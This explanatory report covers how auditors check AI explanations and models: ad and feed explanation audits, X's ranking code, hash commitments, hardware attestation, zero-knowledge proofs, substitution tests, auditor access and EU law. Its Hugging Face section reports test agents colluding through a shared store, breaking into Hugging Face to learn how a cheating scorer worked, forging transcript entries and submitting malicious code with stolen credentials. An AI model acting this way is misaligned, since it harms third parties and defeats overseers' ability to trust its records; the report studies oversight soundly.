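In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues tested the explanations Facebook gives when a user asks why an advertisement appeared. They wrote a browser extension that recorded the advertisements volunteers saw and Facebook's explanations for them. They then bought advertisements aimed at the same volunteers, so they could compare each explanation with the targeting criteria they had chosen.

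Facebook's ad explanations were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. Apart from basic details such as age and location, an explanation named at most one of the characteristics the advertiser had selected. If there were several, Facebook appeared to favour the most common one. For example, if an advertiser selected people interested in both cooking and a particular illness, the explanation might mention only cooking, because more people are interested in it. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive criterion by adding a common one. Some explanations also suggested characteristics the advertiser had not selected.

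The researchers got reliable evidence by buying advertisements, without seeing any of Facebook's code. But they knew only what they had asked Facebook to do. Facebook also decides which eligible users see an advertisement, and this method can't reveal all the reasons for that choice. An explanation that listed every criterion the advertiser had selected could still omit something that influenced Facebook's decision.

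In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) examined TikTok's explanations of why it recommended videos. Outsiders cannot set the true reasons for a recommendation, so the researchers used automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled. If an account has never posted a comment, an explanation that it commented on similar videos must be false. They found explanations that conflicted with the accounts' behaviour, and many others that were very general. For example, a statement that a video is popular in the user's country may be true, but it does little to explain why TikTok chose it over thousands of other popular videos.

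This method catches false explanations better than it confirms true ones. If an account has liked many cooking videos and TikTok gives that as the reason for recommending another, the explanation matches the account's history. The recommendation may still have come from something else, such as how long the account watched an earlier video. To find out, the researchers would have to change one kind of behaviour at a time and see how the recommendations changed. They would also need many accounts, because TikTok's feed varies from one session to the next.

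Neither study could establish that a company meant to mislead its users. Facebook might have shown a single characteristic to keep its explanations short, and a false TikTok explanation could come from a programming error or a badly chosen standard phrase. A deliberate attempt to hide the real reason would have produced the same output. Evidence of intent would have to come from inside the company, such as an email, a design document or code like Volkswagen's test curves. An auditor can still require the company to correct a false explanation without proving why it was false.

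### X's recommendation code

Publishing code can help outsiders understand a recommendation system, but it leaves out much of what they need. In March 2023, Twitter (now X) published a large part of the code that selected posts for users' feeds. It withheld the training data and model weights, citing user safety and privacy.

The code showed how the system collected possible posts, ranked them and applied filters. A neural network estimated the probability that a user would react to a post in various ways, such as liking it or replying. The system multiplied each probability by a fixed number and added the results:

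score = 0.5 · P(like) + 13.5 · P(reply) + …

Under these weights, which the company published with its description of the network, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Suppose one post has a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has a 5% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. From likes and replies alone, the first scores 0.235 and the second 0.43, so the second ranks higher. An outsider could use the formula to reject a claim that the system simply showed people the posts they were most likely to like.

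But the formula does not explain why the network predicted more replies to one post than to another. The network might have learned that a user replies to friends, to questions, or to posts that make them angry. Outsiders did not have the network's weights, so they could not run it on two posts that differed in only one respect, and they could not retrain it without the data.

Readers also found labels in the code that identified posts by Elon Musk, the company's owner, and by Democrats and Republicans. The company said it used the labels only to collect statistics, and it removed them. Readers could check whether any rule in the published code used these labels to change a post's rank, but they could not rule out that the network had learned to identify the same authors through other information and treat them differently, just as the lender's model could use a postcode in place of group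 membership.

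## Proving that the reviewed system is the one in use

Readers of X's published code had no way to check that X's servers were running it. Every review has this problem, because an auditor examines one copy of a system at one time, while customers get their decisions later, from machines she does not control. Several techniques solve parts of the problem, and an auditor usually needs more than one.

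### Fixing the model before the audit

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and with a good hash function nobody knows how to find two different files that give the same string. Suppose the lender hashes its file of weights in March and publishes the string somewhere it can't later edit, such as a newspaper. In April it gives the auditor the file. She hashes it and compares the two strings. If the lender has changed even one weight since March, say from −3 to 0, the strings won't match. In June, a court hearing the refused applicant's case can run the same check on whatever file the lender brings.

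The published string is a simple commitment. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) requires a commitment to be binding, so that no other file matches it, and hiding, so that it reveals nothing about the file. A plain hash of the lender's weights would be binding but not hiding. The network has only eight numbers, most of them round, so a competitor could hash guesses until one matched the published string. The lender can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, and can give that number to the auditor so the auditor can still check the hash.

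With a large model, the provider can hash the file in pieces, then keep hashing the results in pairs until one string remains, which serves as the commitment. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the provider can later reveal chosen parts of the data and prove that they match the commitment. For a file of a billion pieces, the proof for each piece needs only about 30 hashes.

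The commitment should cover everything that affects the decision and the explanation, including the threshold, the software versions and the reference population for SHAP. If the lender committed only to the weights, it could raise the threshold from 4 to 5 without changing the hash. The lender also needs a new commitment for every update. Chou and colleagues recommend keeping dated copies of old versions for later disputes.

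A commitment doesn't show that the lender uses the file it committed to. The lender could commit to a fair model, give that model to the auditor, and run a different one for customers.

### From source code to running programs

Auditors read source code, but computers run compiled programs, like the ones the Volkswagen researchers had to decipher. A provider could show an auditor clean source code and run a program compiled from different code.

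In a reproducible build, the provider gives the auditor the source code, the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, and all the build settings. The auditor compiles the program herself and compares its hash with the hash of the provider's program. If the hashes match, the provider's program comes from the code she read.

Ordinary builds often fail this test even when nobody has tampered with them. A compiler may write the date or a folder name into the program, or process files in a different order each time. Programmers have to remove these differences first, because a changed date alters the hash just as a hidden rule would. The auditor also needs a compiler from someone other than the provider, since a doctored compiler could insert instructions that appear in no source file, and it would insert them in her build too.

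Retraining a model to check its weights is the equivalent of rebuilding a program from its source code. A small credit model retrained with a fixed random seed may come out identical, but a large model rarely will, because rounding differs slightly between machines. Even a matching build doesn't show which program the lender's machines have loaded.

### Hardware attestation

Some processors can report what software they have loaded. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key. As the machine starts, the chip hashes each piece of software before running it and stores the hashes where the software can't overwrite them. The auditor sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the stored hashes. She checks the signature against the manufacturer's public certificate and compares the hashes with those from her own build. The random number stops the lender from sending her an old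 report.

An attestation signature covers the software the machine loaded, but a security flaw in that software might let somebody change its behaviour afterwards. *AViD Workshop 2026* is therefore a little too strong in describing attestation as a way to prove that nobody has tampered with the code running on AI chips.

The attested program must also check the weights against the commitment before loading them, and sign every decision and explanation with a key that exists only inside the program. Otherwise, the lender could keep one attested machine for auditors and use another for customers, and the attestation would not show which system produced the refused applicant's letter.

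Attestation adds little computing time, but Xia and colleagues point out that it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the design of the chip's protected area. A lender with the skill can also attack the chip directly, because it has physical possession of the machine. If the reviewed code takes its reasons from a stock list, attestation will confirm only that the machine has loaded that code.

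### Proving an explanation without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets the lender prove that it carried out a calculation correctly on its committed weights, without showing them to anyone. The proof relies on mathematics rather than on trust in a chip.

The lender first writes each step of the calculation as an equation that links the weights, the applicant's data and the intermediate results. For the applicant at (5, 1), the network's second unit receives 1 + 5/10 − 1 = 0.5, and her score is 5 − 3 × 0.5 = 3.5. The proof system combines these equations into polynomials and compares them at random points that the lender can't predict. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false result almost certainly causes a mismatch. For functions awkward to write as equations, such as exponentials, the lender proves that each input-output pair appears in a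 public table.

ExpProof uses this method to prove that LIME explanations were computed correctly. The lender commits to its weights in advance and either commits to LIME's settings or publishes them. The network's layout is public. With each decision, the applicant receives an explanation and a proof that she can check.

To stop the lender from repeating LIME's random draw until it likes the explanation, ExpProof has the lender commit to one random number beforehand and the applicant send another with her query. Their sum determines all the altered copies. The proof shows that the committed model produced the decision for every copy and that the lender weighted the copies correctly by their distance from the original.

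Finally, LIME fits a simple formula to these decisions. The lender proves a limit on how well any such formula could fit them and shows that its own formula comes close to that limit. This is faster than repeating the fit inside the proof.

Yadav and colleagues tested the system on Adult, German Credit and another credit dataset. They used neural networks with two layers of 16 units, and random forests, which combined the results of five or six decision trees. Every explanation used 300 altered copies. For the neural networks, a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes to generate on a 64-processor server and at most 0.12 seconds to check, and was no larger than 13 kilobytes. The proof system required rounding the weights to four decimal places, which reduced accuracy by about 1%.

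BorderLIME is a version of LIME that first searches for a nearby case with the opposite decision and explains the model there. Proving a BorderLIME explanation took 4.85 minutes, compared with 1.17 minutes for the equivalent version of ordinary LIME. Either time is acceptable for a loan letter, but the networks tested had only a few hundred weights.

### Valid proofs of misleading explanations

A lender can prove that it followed its declared method and still give an unfaithful explanation. Suppose it proves a LIME explanation for the applicant at (5, 1), based on copies of the applicant with each number changed by at most 0.1. The highest score among the copies is 3.87, for an income of 5.1 and a group value of 0.9. This is below the threshold of 4, so the model refuses every copy, and the LIME explanation shows no effect from either income or group membership. BorderLIME would start from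 the nearest approved case, with an income of about 5.04 and a group value of about 0.84, and would show group membership as the main factor. The lender could prove either explanation, so it only has to declare the method it prefers before the audit.

A better proof system would not solve this problem, because a complicated model has no unique true explanation. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that ExpProof cannot stop a provider from training a model to make biased decisions while producing innocuous explanations. LIME would run correctly on such a model, and the proof would be valid.

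ExpProof rules out invented reasons, random draws chosen to give a convenient explanation, and a separate model kept for explanations. The commitment to a model also makes direct tests of the decisions more useful. If every decision comes with a proof that the committed model made it, an incoherent pair of decisions found today is evidence about the model that refused an applicant in March.

### Proofs of training

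Yadav and colleagues suggest proofs of training as a defence against models built to mislead. The provider would prove that it produced the committed weights by running a declared training program on committed data. If the program rewarded innocuous explanations, an auditor who read it could see that.

Such proofs are slow to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image classifier. Xia and colleagues list a system for low-rank fine-tuning, which adjusts a language model by training a small set of extra weights. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, each proof takes 122 to 249 seconds per step, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks.

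Liang and colleagues avoid this burden by proving a test result instead. The auditor chooses a measure, such as the difference in the model's error between two groups. The provider commits to its weights before the auditor chooses the test cases, so it can't adapt the model to them. The provider then proves the committed model's result on those cases without revealing the weights. Liang and colleagues report a proving time of 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights and 512 tokens of text, based on timing the main operations separately, not on a complete audit. The test result also describes only the finished model, not how the provider trained it.

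Chou and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that a proof of training certifies only a possible training run. The provider supplies the data, the details of the run and the model, so it can engineer data that produce the model it wants. Liu and Yang's network with the missing deaths would have passed, because they did train it on the altered records. The proof also doesn't reveal discarded models, so pre-registration is still necessary.

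Someone other than the provider could commit to the data. For instance, a credit bureau could hash each repayment record when it arrives. The auditor would then have to check that the training program used all the records, or excluded some only under a well-justified rule.

### The cost of proving what a language model wrote

Proofs for language models now take much less computing time than they did with zkLLM, a system from 2024. Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype, in November 2026. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) described a system for openly available models. The table gives the time each system needs on a single graphics processor.

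| System | Model | Text covered | Time to prove | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2,048 tokens | 803 seconds | Under 0.2 MB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights, about 17 billion active per token | 1,024 tokens | About 9 seconds | 19 MB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion weights | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 141 MB |

The processors and levels of security differ, so the table shows the rough scale of proving times rather than a ranking. FlashProve's time is calculated from the 110 tokens per second reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), and applies when the system proves many requests together. Checking a proof on ordinary processors takes about 17 seconds with FlashProve and 19 with Sable. The start-up Attestable claims 53 to 77 tokens per second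 for another model but has not published its code, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

Proving a reply still takes far more computing time than producing it. FlashProve uses 70 to 95 times as much processor time as ordinary software needs to process the same text. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove the tokens as its own engine takes to compute them, which Solberg prices at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens.

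A provider is unlikely to pay this for every reply, but an auditor could demand proofs for a random sample after customers have received their replies. As with the lender's letters, checking 459 replies gives a 99% chance of catching at least one substitution if 1% of replies are substituted. At Sable's price, the 459 proofs would cost about $29.

The two new systems, FlashProve and Sable, have different limitations. FlashProve hides the weights, so a customer can check that every reply came from the same committed model but needs an auditor who has seen the weights to identify that model. Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve, writes that it checks only one token per request by default and still accepts a reply that the provider has cut short. Sable checks the whole reply, including random choices between tokens and the decision to stop, but its proofs reveal some information about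 the weights. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a secret model completely.

Some researchers save money by checking only part of the calculation. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculation for a sample of the model's layers and includes one run with a 70-billion-weight model. If an auditor checks 8 of 80 layers at random, she will notice if the provider has replaced the whole model, but she has only a 10% chance of finding a change to a single layer.

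Even a complete proof shows only that the committed model wrote its stated reasoning, not that the reasoning is faithful.

### Small numerical differences between machines

These proofs require exact whole-number arithmetic, whereas language models normally run on rounded decimals. With rounding, the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

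*DiFR* (2025) explains that the order of calculations often depends on how many requests a server is handling. The resulting differences are tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, such a difference can change which one comes next, and therefore the rest of the reply.

FlashProve and Sable therefore prove the output of a version of the model that uses whole numbers, and the provider would have to use that version for its customers too. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the most probable token of FlashProve's version at every position. This is to be expected, because in tests on ordinary text that version's top choice differed from the usual model's at at least 6.8% of positions. If such differences were independent, a 100-token reply would match at every position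 less than once in a thousand times. An auditor who treated every mismatch as fraud would routinely accuse honest providers.

Switching to whole numbers also reduces accuracy somewhat. Solberg found that the whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics.

Another approach is to make ordinary arithmetic repeatable. Software that always adds in the same order gives identical results on the same type of hardware, so an auditor can rerun a request and look for an exact match. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes generating tokens the fast way, rechecking them with a fixed order of addition before the customer sees them, and rolling back any that don't match. *TAO* (2025) instead accepts any result within a set tolerance for each operation, so a dishonest provider could alter results within that tolerance. *DiFR*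 expects auditors to keep needing statistical tests because providers use many kinds of hardware and software.

### Comparing the service with the reviewed weights

For the lender's small network, an auditor can collect customers' decision letters and run the customers' data through the reviewed weights. If the results do not match the letters, something else made the decision, unless the score is extremely close to the threshold. A language model's replies vary, so the auditor has to compare patterns across many of them.

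*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that uses one reply per prompt from the service. For example, the auditor generates 99 replies to a prompt with the reviewed weights, adds the service's reply, and ranks all 100 by a score such as their probability under the reviewed model. If the service uses the same model in the same way, its reply is equally likely to take any rank. If its replies cluster near the top or bottom over many prompts, the service is using a different model or different settings. The test works with natural questions, so it is harder for a provider to recognise.

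Providers can make detection harder by replacing the model with a compressed copy, or by substituting another model for only some requests. Honest providers also change the pattern of replies when they adjust how randomly the model picks words or add hidden instructions. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, distinguishes these honest changes from substitution by examining individual replies. Honest changes mostly shift all the replies together, whereas occasional substitution produces a few that stay improbable under the advertised model whatever the settings. The company reports that the method detects low rates of substitution with few queries while controlling false alarms.

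A cooperating provider can attach a compact fingerprint of the model's activations to each reply, and an auditor with the weights can recompute it. *TOPLOC* reports that this method detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its tests, with no false alarms. But a provider could write the reply with a cheaper model and then run the reviewed model over the text just to produce the fingerprint. The auditor should also check how likely the reviewed model would be to generate that text.

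Like other tests based on queries, these comparisons can miss a model that behaves differently only on inputs the auditor never submits, such as applications that mention a particular religion.

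## What auditors are allowed to see

An auditor needs a reviewed model's weights to run customers' cases through it, but providers of large commercial models seldom share them with outsiders. A January 2024 survey by Casper and colleagues found that the known outside audits of leading systems had relied on queries and a few documents, such as short published model summaries. Some auditors had much more access by the end of 2026. Providers usually decide how much an auditor sees, though in a few cases it is set by law.

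### Arguments for access and for secrecy

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. The auditor has to guess which of countless inputs to try, and a provider that knows her tests can prepare the model for them. She also sees only the combined output of the system's parts. If a chatbot's answer never mentions religion, she can't tell whether the model left it out or a separate filter deleted it.

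With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, instead of guessing. She can also retrain a copy of the model, which can bring out behaviour that ordinary queries never show. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a language model's safety training. Records of how the provider built the model help her trace a fault to the data or to a decision by the developers.

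This argument is strongest when the auditor doesn't know what she is looking for. If she has a definite question, such as whether the lender's model uses group membership, she can often answer it with queries. The measurements by Goyal and colleagues fit this pattern, since deeper access hardly improved estimates of the gap between groups but did help expose falsified answers.

Providers reply that their code and training methods are trade secrets. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act, Google claimed there would "always be better methods" of checking a system than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Google was wrong to say "always", because someone had to read the code to find the undisclosed function in New York's DNA software.

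Privacy and security are the other objections. A model can reveal personal data from its training set. According to Charnock and colleagues, an auditor who sees a model's word probabilities may be able to work out its size and parts of its design, and one who tests its safeguards learns how to get around them. An auditor who works for several companies may also accidentally carry know-how from one to another. Attackers target auditors too. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got no sensitive information.

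These are good reasons to stop auditors from copying or publishing what they see, but weaker reasons to stop them from looking. Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the provider's machines but can't take the weights away. Charnock and colleagues add precautions from other industries, such as accounts that expire, logs of every file an auditor opens, and reading rooms on the provider's premises. Zero-knowledge proofs can settle some questions without revealing the weights to anyone.

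If an auditor works on the provider's machines and relies on the provider's software to report the model's activations, a dishonest provider can make it report false ones. The auditor can't recompute the activations elsewhere, so she would need an independent check of the software, such as hardware attestation.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access also takes up the provider's staff time. They suggest that the benefits may outweigh this burden, because companies often agree to outside assessments that no law requires. But companies chose those audits, which are limited, so their agreement is only weak evidence that more intrusive audits would be worth the burden.

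### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The EU has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose models, such as large language models. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues try to fill this gap with three levels of access, which they match to three standards in the code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the code | Suggested use |
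|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries only | Minimal | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Some internal results, such as word probabilities | Substantial | "State of the art" | Releases with much greater abilities |
| AL3 | Full access, including activations and retraining | Comprehensive | "More innovative" | Step-changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

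Time also limits what auditors can do with their access. The evaluators Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The levels are meant for tests of dangerous abilities, where a minor update rarely matters much. They suit explanations less well, because a small update to the lender's model could change the reasons in many letters without affecting the model's accuracy. An auditor of the letters might therefore need the weights after every update.

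*Frontier AI Auditing* defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade audits by how much confidence they justify. At AAL-1, the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and examine the whole organisation. The paper recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company only at AAL-4, and according to the paper, neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

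If the paper is right, no current audit of a leading AI company can rule out fairwashing. But the scale applies to entire companies, and a verifier can already prove specific claims about a small credit model.

The same paper suggests ways to reconcile access with secrecy. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material on site, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. In some cases, regulators could receive the full report and the public a redacted one. For material too sensitive to share at all, an AI system could write a summary, though the auditor would have to trust the summary. The paper also proposes that audit findings lapse automatically when the system changes too much for them to remain valid.

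### Legal powers to inspect code and models

The EU's AI Act gives public authorities powers of inspection, but it gives private auditors and refused applicants no right to read code. The Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, and Article 74 entitles national authorities to see the documentation and the training and test data of high-risk systems where their work requires it. To get source code, an authority has to make a reasoned request. It must need the code to check whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and it must have exhausted the tests and checks it can do with the data and documents, or found them insufficient.

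Allowing access to code only as a last resort protects trade secrets, but it favours a provider with a convincing false description. If the documents leave out a step, as those for New York's DNA software did, but are still consistent with the authority's tests, the authority has no obvious grounds for asking to see the code.

Article 74 also mentions source code but not weights, so the lender might have to hand over only its three-line program. An authority may be able to get the weights under its general powers to demand technical data about a product. The Act mentions trained models and their parameters in its rules for the outside bodies that certify some high-risk systems before sale, but providers of credit-scoring models assess their own systems.

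Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself when the information it has requested is not enough to judge whether the provider complies, or when it is investigating risks that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. These experts are the closest the Act comes to outside auditors with a legal claim to see code.

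Not all of this applies yet. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Until December 2027, an authority has no high-risk requirements to check the lender against, so it has no basis under Article 74 for demanding the lender's code. The Act set a separate starting date of 2 August 2026 for Article 92.

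Trade agreements limit when governments can demand source code. Under Article 19.16 of the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, no member may require a company from another member to hand over source code, or algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of selling its software. Regulators and courts may still require the code for a specific investigation or proceeding, if they protect it from disclosure. This exception would cover a regulator investigating a complaint about the lender's letters, but a law requiring every foreign supplier to submit its code to private auditors before sale would be much harder to defend.

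American audit laws mostly don't cover explanations. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, in which an independent auditor compares results by sex and by race or ethnicity. The auditor can do this from records of decisions and doesn't have to check the reasons given to applicants. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Goyal and colleagues note that the law defines these narrowly, around death, injury and catastrophic risk outside an evaluation, so it did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken into another company's systems during a test.

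### Rights to an explanation

A refused applicant has a stronger claim to an explanation than to the code. In February 2025, in Case C-203/22, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what the GDPR's right to "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too great a risk. She wanted to know how the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had reached that result, and the agency cited trade secrecy.

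The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because the person could not understand it. The words "actually applied" make faithfulness a legal requirement, which an invented reason or a SHAP result computed on a stand-in model would not meet.

The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell the person the extent to which a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which Hinns and colleagues found easy to cherry-pick. The lender could truthfully tell the applicant at (5, 1) that she would have succeeded with an income of 5.8, without mentioning her group. This might not satisfy the Court, because the explanation leaves out a principle that the lender applied.

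The Court rejected national rules that automatically put trade secrets ahead of a person's access to information. A company that claims secrecy has to show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the two interests and decides what the person may see. An official can then compare an explanation with the system behind it, but only if somebody complains and the official has the skill to make the comparison.

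Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation, but it may have bought the system from somebody else and know little about how it works. The right does not include access to the model. Because it applies only to high-risk systems, the postponement probably delays it too.

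A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires large online platforms to tell users the main factors behind advertisements and recommendations. It also allows the Commission to order the largest platforms to give access to their algorithms and explain them. The Commission could therefore compare TikTok's stated reasons with its code, which the researchers who used automated accounts could not do.

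### The Hugging Face investigation

In August 2026, three outside researchers tried to determine whether the stated reasoning of language models that act on their own shows why they did something harmful. The month before, OpenAI had been testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to use a given weakness to break into a program and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages through a shared software store, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

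OpenAI let two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' messages and chains of thought. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. Their remit excluded the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems and OpenAI's planned remedies.

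OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit they received 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To test how complete this set was, they drew 100 messages at random and looked for the actions that had produced them. They concluded that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They also learned on that visit that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a stage in a project, was the name of an agent.

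The agents' reasoning suggested a motive for attacking Hugging Face that an auditor could not have found in OpenAI's code. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. They worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks, but they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

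The messages support this account, since hundreds of agents discussed the same plan with one another. But the investigators could not test it by experiment, because about 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI deactivated after the incident. With access to that model, they could have truthfully told new agents that no scorer would read their transcripts, then checked whether the agents still looked for ways to tamper with the scoring. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full investigation could take weeks or months and would require complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour.

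Some agents had worked out how to make their transcripts show one command while they ran another. METR found forged entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. It found no subtler forgeries, but acknowledges that a good enough forgery might leave no trace. An auditor of AI agents therefore has to consider that the system may have altered the evidence, even if the provider is honest.

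A two-million-token transcript contains roughly 1.5 million words, which would take a person about 100 hours to read, and many transcripts were longer. Nobody could have read all the material in the time available, so the investigators had AI agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used by the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack.

The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the attackers' point of view. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. The first AI reader didn't make the deception clear. A second suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other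 agents had approved the plan. METR saw no specific case of a reader deliberately misleading it, but can't rule out that some did.

The public has to take more on trust than the investigators did. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the public one, and METR paraphrased others. Readers can't check a paraphrase against the original wording, a serious limitation when that wording is the evidence. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

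METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits for the work. It also admits that trying not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future affected its judgement in drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. It praises OpenAI for sharing unredacted transcripts and answering questions during a busy period.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies for longer periods, and OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar commitment. The negotiations were difficult. Both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report carried by CNA. Anthropic announced its agreement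 with METR in October, and OpenAI announced four assessors in November.

The table lists the main terms. Anthropic's terms come from its announcement, as reported by CNA and Infobae. OpenAI's come from announcements by OpenAI and its assessors, which ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones quote and describe.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
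| Who | Six METR employees, with company computers and office space | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, on separate projects |
| What they see | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams do | Saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, as each project needs |
| What the company withholds | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | In Apollo's case, anything OpenAI withholds because of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property |
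| Talking to staff | Employees may share information much as they would with a colleague | OpenAI selects the staff Apollo can speak to and approves those available to Transluce |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI promises public reports |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks one of Anthropic's redactions was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what the redaction hides. This gives readers an outside opinion on passages they can't see. METR (2026) did something similar when it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It examined all five redactions and concluded that disclosing the passages would have hurt Anthropic somewhat and added little to the public's understanding of the risk. It also noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property was only commercially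 sensitive.

Anthropic is setting up three tiers of evaluators. METR is the only one in the top tier, and the others have weaker rights. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. One of them, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public.

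The exclusion of model architecture would matter in an audit of explanations, because an auditor needs the architecture as well as the weights to run a model on her own computer. Without the architecture, METR has to rely on Anthropic's software for a model's answers and activations, which may be acceptable for most of METR's work on risk.

Some critics say there are too few evaluators. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replies that banks get whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure, and that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. This concern seems well founded,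 since the three people in the Hugging Face investigation had to leave most of the reading to AI. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security welcomes the agreement as exactly the oversight people have been asking for. Krell also prefers it to nothing, but would treat it as a pilot.

Other experts doubt the evaluators' independence because the companies choose them. METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, but it does take free access and computing credits from the companies. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey behind it was small and its questions were too coarse. This is good evidence that METR will criticise a company that gives it access. It doesn't show how a company would respond to much more damaging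 findings, and a company can decline to invite an evaluator back.

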